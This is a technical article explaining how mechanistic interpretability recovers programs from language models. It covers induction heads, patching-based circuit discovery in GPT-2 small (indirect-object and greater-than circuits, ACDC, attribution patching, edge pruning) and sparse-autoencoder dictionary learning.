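# Recovering programs from trained language models with circuit finding and dictionary learning

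## What would count as recovering a program?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its designers write the network's layout and the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers called weights. The methods that the trained model uses to complete a name or add two numbers are not written by the designers but stored in the weights by training. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these methods. Researchers use circuit finding to look for the small set of a model's parts that produce a given behaviour, and dictionary learning to split the model's internal activity into pieces that each have their own meaning.

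Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, connect today's circuit finding with work in the 1990s that extracted finite-state automata from recurrent neural networks. These automata are simple machines with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The project's present form owes most to a comparison with software. A compiled program is a long run of machine instructions without variable names or comments, and a reverse engineer works back from it to readable source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares a network's weights to the program binary, its architecture to the processor, and its internal activity to the contents of memory.

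Olah takes the comparison seriously mainly because models have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, so nobody can learn what a model does by trying them all. Yet programmers understand software with equally many possible inputs, because the code is a compact description that covers all of them. A model's weights are also a finite description, though a very long one.

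### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words: "Dursley" may become "D", "urs" and "ley". A lookup table gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at position *i* in layer *l* as

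$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *f* from its MLP (the "multilayer perceptron"). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into an output score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher scores mean higher probabilities.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at every position so far into a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives, and the shares add up to one. The value matrix picks out what to carry from each attended position, and the output matrix writes the attention-weighted sum into the current position's stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues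 (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and that this job is separable from that of the value and output matrices, which determine what moves and how it affects the stream it is added to.

The MLP processes each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function that maps most negative values close to zero, and adds the result back to the stream along a fixed direction. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes for a particular input.

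### Features, superposition and circuits

The basic vocabulary of the field comes from work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. Their best evidence was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. They worked out from the weights how earlier detectors feed each curve neuron, then set the weights of a replacement by hand. The replacement behaved much like the original, which would be unlikely if they had misread the weights.

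A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that a model represents internally, usually as a direction. Olah points out that if any function of the input could be a feature, "car and cat" would qualify as well as "car" does. No one has a fully satisfactory rule for excluding it.

Neurons are inconvenient units because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and we can't tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

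The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. It kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but represented more than two when each was rarely active.

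Overlapping features cause little error only if they are rarely active together. For example, five feature directions spaced evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of about 0.31, which a threshold can remove, and the other two get negative readings, which the nonlinear function sets to zero. But when two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, each gets a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them gets 0.62. Researchers still dispute whether superposition explains the neurons of full-size language models.

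A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. In *Zoom In*, the parts were features; later researchers also used whole attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablation, in which they remove a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average and see what changes.

### The induction head

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found the field's standard example, the induction head, in a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. An induction head continues a sequence of the form "A B … A" with "B". After the string "Mr D urs ley and Mr D" (adapted from an example in Rai and colleagues), the likely next token is "urs", and two heads in successive layers produce it.

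The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the current position's stream as a tag. The second-layer head is the induction head. At the final "D", its query amounts to "preceded by D", and it compares that query with the tags.

| Position | Token | Tag from the first head | Matches the query at position 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
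| 1 | Mr | none | no |
| 2 | D | preceded by Mr | no |
| 3 | urs | preceded by D | **yes** |
| 4 | ley | preceded by urs | no |
| 5 | and | preceded by ley | no |
| 6 | Mr | preceded by and | no |
| 7 | D | preceded by Mr | no |

The head therefore attends to the token at position 3. Its value and output matrices carry that token's identity to position 7 and raise the score of "urs". If no tag matches, the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

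One layer is not enough for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that before the first head acts, "urs" and the second "D" have no information in common, so a query has nothing to match. One-layer models instead use learned associations among three tokens, which cause characteristic errors. For example, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

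Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also examined the weights. If the account is right, the matrix that compares queries with tags should pair each token with itself, and so should the matrix that maps attended tokens to output scores. Such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues, and both matrices did for all the induction heads. According to a later correction, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head version is the minimal one.

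This weight analysis becomes much harder in larger models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) instead defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the output score of the token it attends to (copying). Real heads meet both conditions to varying degrees. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, pass thresholds for both.

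### Four levels of recovery

The word "recovered" covers very different achievements, and the induction head is simple enough to show how far apart they are.

The least ambitious result is a list of features. In this example, it would contain "the current token is D", "the previous token was D" and "the next token will be urs". A researcher could use the list to predict when each feature will be active on new text. For example, the second should be active at any token that follows a "D". The researcher couldn't use the list to predict what the model will do. A network can carry information that no later part uses, so two models with the same list could continue the string differently.

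A graph for one prompt adds the connections. It shows that the "D" at position 2 feeds the tag at position 3, that the tag and the final "D" together direct attention, and that this raises the score of "urs". One can use the graph to predict that erasing the tag at position 3 should lower the score of "urs" on this prompt, but it gives much weaker grounds for predictions about other prompts. Elhage and colleagues first looked at their heads on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and they warned that one text cannot give much confidence about how a head behaves in general. Olsson and colleagues describe a simpler head that attends to any earlier token that would plausibly fit next, and on a page about the Dursleys it could look the same as the head in this graph.

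A circuit for a task template settles that kind of doubt. The template might be "random tokens, then the same tokens again", and the claim is that the same components perform the task whichever tokens are used. The circuit predicts the model's behaviour on untested sequences and the average damage from ablating each component. It can also turn out to be incomplete. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations of the top induction head in small open models, scored on a synthetic copying task. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, ablating the head changed the score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The head matters, but a circuit made only of attention heads would leave out an MLP that matters at least as much.

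A program is an explicit procedure that gives the model's output for every input in its domain, whatever the length or wording. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, similarly describe the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation that might be as explicit as pseudocode. A first attempt at a program for the induction head is to find every earlier position whose preceding token equals the current token, raise the score of the token at each of those positions, and do nothing if there are none. One could write this in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Unlike the circuit, the program makes predictions outside the template, for example when "D" was followed by "urs" once and by "an" later, or when the two occurrences of "D" are fifty thousand tokens apart.

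Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because the weights and architecture together are already such a procedure. The definition must also require the procedure to be readable. Elhage and colleagues, for example, could rewrite their one-layer models exactly as tables of token associations. No algorithmic mystery remained, but a single head's table had about 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their understanding of it to understanding a large database.

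The short procedure has the opposite fault. It is readable, but it may not be what the model computes at every length. Suppose the matching position gets an attention score 10 points above all the others. Attention shares are proportional to the exponential of the score, so among *n* positions the match receives

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}.$$

That is 96 per cent with a thousand tokens of text and 18 per cent with a hundred thousand. The push towards "urs" shrinks accordingly, although no weight has changed.

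Matching outputs would also not show which mechanism a model uses. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head in models whose residual stream carries position information. The head finds the earlier "D", reads its position, and attends to the next one. Both versions output "urs", but erasing the tag at position 3 would disable only the version that relies on tags. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes, and not only what it outputs.

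Trained models depart from the clean rule. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a common training corpus had already appeared earlier in the same context, so training constantly involves copying. Even so, ordinary transformers failed a trivial copying task once the vocabulary was large. Another test hid a seven-digit number in 1,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler text, up to sixteen times the length used in pretraining, and an ordinary model with full attention averaged 49.7 out of 100 at retrieving it. A program for such a model would have to reproduce its errors as well as its successes.

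## How are circuits found among a model's own parts?

Elhage and colleagues could check the induction head against the weights, but GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the work below, is too large for that, with 12 layers that each have 12 heads and an MLP. Researchers instead find circuits in such models by experiment. They change one part's activation, let the rest of the model run, and measure how much the output changes.

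### Activation patching

Activation patching measures an activation's causal effect by replacing the activation with its value from another input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this method and a refinement of it to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

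The experiment needs a second, corrupted prompt of the same length that lacks the cue for the answer. One choice is the same sentence with "Sally" as the giver. To test one head, a researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute from the altered value.
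4. Record the logit difference again. The change is the head's effect on this prompt.

The researcher repeats this for every head and averages over many prompts. For a component *n*, an original prompt *x*, a corrupted prompt *x′* and an output measure *L*, the effect is

$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')) - L(x)\big].$$

Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. If patching a head brings the difference close to zero, the head carries information that the model uses to choose between the names.

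Patching in the head's output from a nearly identical sentence removes only the information that differs between the two sentences. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it also removes what the head contributes to every sentence, which later layers may rely on, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits what the experiment can detect. In a transformer like GPT-2, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so every activation before "Sally" is the same in both runs. A head whose output just after the first "John" is essential would show no effect, because the patch would replace that output with an identical copy. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the corrupted sentence, so the experiment can detect such heads too.

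An ordinary patch also affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through another head. Path patching refines this by sending the replaced activation only along chosen paths, while the rest of the model receives the original. Wang and colleagues used it to find first the heads that write directly to the logits, then the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

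### Two circuits in GPT-2 small

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. It includes 1.1 per cent of the possible pairs of an attention head and a token position.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the token after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and write its position |
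| Induction heads | the second "John" | attend to the token after the first "John" and supply the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | the final "to" | attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | the final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | the final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
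| Backup name mover heads (8) | the final "to" | take over if the name movers are missing |

Together the heads carry out a short procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", and the name itself matters less. The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads, which elsewhere continue repeated sequences, help supply this position signal. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position signal from these heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

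With every head outside the circuit set to its average output, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's. This test left the MLPs intact, but GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit omits parts that the model needs.

Patching one part at a time can't reveal a part that matters only when another is missing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads compensated.

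The procedure also has a gap, since it gives no answer when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Repeating "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, but the circuit still correctly predicted errors outside the original templates.

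MLPs are central to the circuit in the other standard example. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the probability of endings above 32 minus the probability of the rest. Their corrupted prompts used 1701 as the starting year. Seven attention heads carry the "32" to the final position, where the MLPs in the last four layers raise the scores of later years. Two of these MLPs raise exactly the years above 32, and the last one favours roughly the next fifty. When everything outside the circuit received corrupted input, the model scored 72.7 per cent on this measure, compared with 81.7 per cent without corruption. When only the circuit received corrupted input, the score was −36.6 per cent.

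### Removing edges one at a time

Both teams chose their experiments by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, which works on edges, the connections between components. The residual stream connects each component to every later one, and patching an edge replaces one term in the sum that the later component reads. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

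ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it replaces the value on each incoming edge, one edge at a time, with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions agree. If the swap raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five of the circuit's component types.

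This search handles redundancy badly. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough for the behaviour, ACDC discards the first one it tests and keeps the second, because removing both would ruin the behaviour. The finished circuit therefore contains only one of the two, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result on one task. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, and its results varied widely with the output measure and the corrupted prompts.

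### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC must run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating the effects, using a shortcut that the researcher Neel Nanda had proposed. If an edge has activation *e* on the original prompt and *e′* on the corrupted one, then patching it changes the output measure *L* by approximately

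$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

Researchers can estimate the effect of patching an edge by multiplying how far the patch would move the activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a very small move. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for all edges at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

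This method, edge attribution patching, matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although its estimates of patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the real effects. Such estimates can still be good enough to separate important edges from the thousands that hardly matter.

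The estimate fails worst where a function is saturated, meaning that it has levelled off. Suppose that a name mover head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John" only, and that the S-inhibition heads put the score of "Mary" *s* = 6 points ahead. The share of attention on "Mary" is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} = 0.998.$$

If patching the S-inhibition heads removes the whole gap, the share falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the curve is almost flat at *s* = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the formula gives (0 − 6) × 0.0025 = −0.015, about a thirtieth of the real effect. The formula makes the S-inhibition heads appear less important the more strongly they widen the gap.

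Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the original prompt. Five points in the example give these slopes:

| Score gap | Share on "Mary" | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.178 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 |
| 3.6 | 0.973 | 0.026 |
| 4.8 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
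| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The average slope is 0.058, so the estimate becomes −0.35, which is still too small but large enough to keep the edge. In a real model, Hanna and colleagues blend the two prompts' token embeddings, also in five steps, and compute all the later activations from each blend. Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable. On the original prompt, the divergence from the full model is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and the plain method gives every edge a score of zero.

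On each of six tasks in GPT-2 small, the new scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching effects. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they left out the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the averaged version included. On the indirect object task, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching passed 80 per cent.

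### Learning which edges to keep

All these scores treat an edge as if its importance didn't depend on which other edges are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and give the edge from component *j* to component *i* a gate *z* between 0 and 1, so that component *i* receives

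$$\sum_j \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big],$$

where *y* is an output on the original prompt and *ỹ* the same output on the corrupted one. Training adjusts the gates to keep the predictions close to the full model's while closing as many gates as possible. At the end, each gate is rounded to 0 or 1.

The method had only a small advantage on indirect object sentences from a single template, but a large one on sentences from thirty templates. The table compares circuits that leave out about 96.6 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges, and a lower divergence is better.

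| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Run time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Guessing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so both older methods did worse than chance on this mixture of templates.

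Bhaskar and colleagues also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model over a hundred times larger, on expressions such as "(not False) and True". They kept 1,041 of 3.9 million edges, and accuracy fell only from 82 to 79.25 per cent, but the circuit disagreed with the full model on one answer in ten. The run took 32 high-end GPUs, and they interpreted only a small region of the circuit. Its unlabelled edges show where the computation happens, but they are far from a readable procedure.

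*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single backward pass. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the attribution formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining image classifiers and other networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the parts that produced it, layer by layer, under rules meant to keep the total constant. The rules treat certain nonlinear factors as fixed numbers. For example, if an MLP neuron multiplies its input by 0.9, the backward pass uses 0.9 even though this factor would change with the input.

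For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the indirect object task, the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 at the same number of passes. Gains for attention outputs were smaller, perhaps partly because the rule for attention holds the attention shares fixed. A part therefore gets credit for what a later head copies from it but not for changing where that head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers.

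### Templates, positions and length

Patching copies activations position by position, so the original and corrupted prompts must line up token for token. Averaging over many prompts also requires each position to play the same role in all of them. Wang and colleagues met this requirement by computing averages separately for each template and labelling the important positions by hand. The greater-than prompts all have the same number of tokens. A circuit found this way describes what a head does at, say, the tenth token of a fourteen-token sentence, but it doesn't specify what the head should do in a sentence of thirty tokens.

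Most automated methods add up each edge's effects over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed that this distorts the ranking of edges. Effects of +5 at one position and −5 at another cancel to zero, and an edge with an effect of 10 at a single position ranks below one with an effect of 1 at each of fourteen positions. On the indirect object task, cancellation alone changed 17.1 per cent of the edges ranked in the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent between different samples of the data.

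One method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the links between positions by estimating what would happen if an attention head received a corrupted query, key or value at one position. To combine scores from sentences of different lengths, it uses a schema, which is a list of labelled spans. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both fill the span "subject". The method adds up the effects within each span, then averages over sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can write and apply the schema. When given hints about which tokens most affected the studied model, it wrote schemas that worked about as well as human ones. The resulting circuits needed far fewer edges to match the full model's answers than circuits that ignore position.

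This removes the need for equal lengths, but the spans must still come in the same order. If a schema puts the recipient's span before the giver's, a sentence that names the giver first needs another schema and a separate analysis. The researcher must still supply the task, its corrupted prompts and a measure of success.

### Reusing what earlier searches learned

The methods so far start from scratch on each new task. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges one at a time, rewarding it for circuits that preserve the model's behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, a single fixed agent also found faithful circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on, without a new search for each.

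*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, on transformers built to contain known circuits. The network then scores edges in models and tasks that were not in its training data. On 16 held-out cases, it ranked a true circuit edge above an edge from outside the circuit with a median probability of 0.946. A method fitted separately to each case reached 0.950, so the network's advantage is that it can be reused without refitting, not that it is more accurate.

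They also work out what separate edge scores leave out. Suppose that patching two edges changes the input of the same component by the vectors *a* and *b*. For small changes, the effect of patching both differs from the sum of the separate effects by about

$$a^{\top} Q\, b,$$

where *Q* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that input. Their network can pass information between neighbouring edges, and without this ability its median score fell to 0.926. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) likewise takes interactions between parts into account. But a network like Tan and colleagues' needs correct circuits to learn from, and there is no established way to get those for ordinary language models.

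## How does dictionary learning extract features?

The circuits in GPT-2 small consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, which are large components with many functions. Each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so a circuit that includes one doesn't show which part of its activity matters. Neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning looks for directions in activation space that each represent one thing, and it can find more of these directions than the space has dimensions.

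Image researchers have used dictionary learning since the 1990s. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains why it suits superposition. Only a few features are active at once, so it might be possible to recover them by searching for a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from a few of those directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

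The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network separate from the language model. A researcher runs the language model on a large amount of text, saves the activation vector at one place for every token, and trains the autoencoder to rebuild these vectors. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation *x* passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

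$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vector *z* is much longer than *x*. Each entry of *z* is a latent, and the ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. Each latent's direction is its column in the decoder matrix, and these columns form the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is only a candidate for a feature.

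Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the values of all the latents, so it penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training needs the sparsity penalty because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in many ways. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model stores three features in it: "French" along (1, 0), "code" along (0, 1) and "recipe" along (0.6, 0.8). A recipe produces the activation (3, 4), which is 5 times the recipe direction, but also 3 times French plus 4 times code. Both have zero error, but the penalty is 5λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the first.

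The encoder has to compute that answer in one step. Suppose each row of the encoder matrix equals its latent's direction. The readings for (3, 4) are then 3, 4 and 5. All three are positive because the recipe direction overlaps with the other two.

| Latent | Reading | ReLU, no bias | ReLU, bias of −4 | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
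| Code | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rebuilt activation | – | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

Without a bias, ReLU keeps the two false readings, so the rebuilt activation is twice as large as it should be. A bias of −4 removes the false readings but also cuts the true one from 5 to 1. The penalty shrinks the true reading too. With λ = 1, the sum of error and penalty is lowest when the recipe latent is 4.5, because lowering it from 5 to 4.5 reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

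The two variants in the last columns separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the *k* largest readings unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Since *k* fixes the number of active latents, the loss needs no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold θ:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

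JumpReLU's penalty counts the active latents and ignores how large they are, so it doesn't shrink them. The thresholds are hard to train because, for any one activation, a tiny change in a threshold θ almost always leaves the count unchanged, so the ordinary gradient of the penalty is zero. Across many activations, though, raising θ slightly does switch off some latents. The researchers estimate this effect from the readings that fall in a narrow window around θ. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK with the same number of active latents. Both remain in use. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama.

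Neither variant removes the ambiguity in the example. If a text is both French and code, each at strength 5, the activation is (5, 5) and the readings are 5 for French, 5 for code and 7 for recipe. TopK with *k* = 1 then keeps only the recipe reading and drops the two correct ones.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed demonstration in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one of these latents was active. No single neuron behaves like this latent, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

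To check whether this was typical, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

Such scores show only that a latent is active on recognisable text. A latent's downstream effects are better evidence, because the autoencoder gets no information about how the rest of the model uses an activation. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

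*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

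Another latent responds to errors in code. It is active on a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Raising its activation made Sonnet print an error message for a correct program. Lowering it made Sonnet give the output a faulty program would have produced without the error.

The dictionaries were far from complete. Sonnet can name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. About 65 per cent of its latents were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. More common concepts were more likely to have a latent. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

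Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent TopK dictionary on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They reduced the share of dead latents to 7 per cent, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild what the active ones miss.

### What the rebuilt activations lose

One can test a dictionary by inserting it into the language model. During a run, the researcher replaces the real activation at one layer with the rebuilt one and lets the later layers continue from there. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, then rises. The usual score compares this rise with the damage from setting the activation to zero:

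$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary scored 79 per cent, and the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 per cent. The second figure makes the dictionary look better than it is, because setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far, and almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.18 with the dictionary. The dictionary scores 98.2 per cent, but a model with a loss of 2.18 may be much weaker than one with a loss of 2.0, because each small improvement in loss takes a lot more computing power.

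Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much computing power it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted at a single layer. It was about 10 per cent of what GPT-4's own pretraining took, so the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct matters a great deal for prediction. The figure doesn't measure what share of GPT-4's features the dictionary contains or how much of its behaviour the dictionary explains.

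Larger dictionaries leave less error, but Gao and colleagues' measurements fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero. Some of the remaining error may be noise. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of the error, so the dictionaries systematically miss some structure. Increasing the size is also not enough to make a dictionary useful, because one with a latent for every activation in the data would reconstruct them all without explaining them.

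### Splitting and absorption

In larger dictionaries, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responds mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded its examples and found ordinary text. In Sonnet, a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

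Feature splitting may be harmless if, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of the features and a large one adds detail.

Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on words beginning with "e", except for "elephant", which has its own latent. The sparsity penalty encourages such exceptions. With separate latents for the first letter and the animal, "elephant" needs two active latents. If training shifts the elephant latent's direction to include "begins with e", that latent alone can produce the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. Anyone who interprets the first latent as "begins with e" would then miss the exception, and there may be many more.

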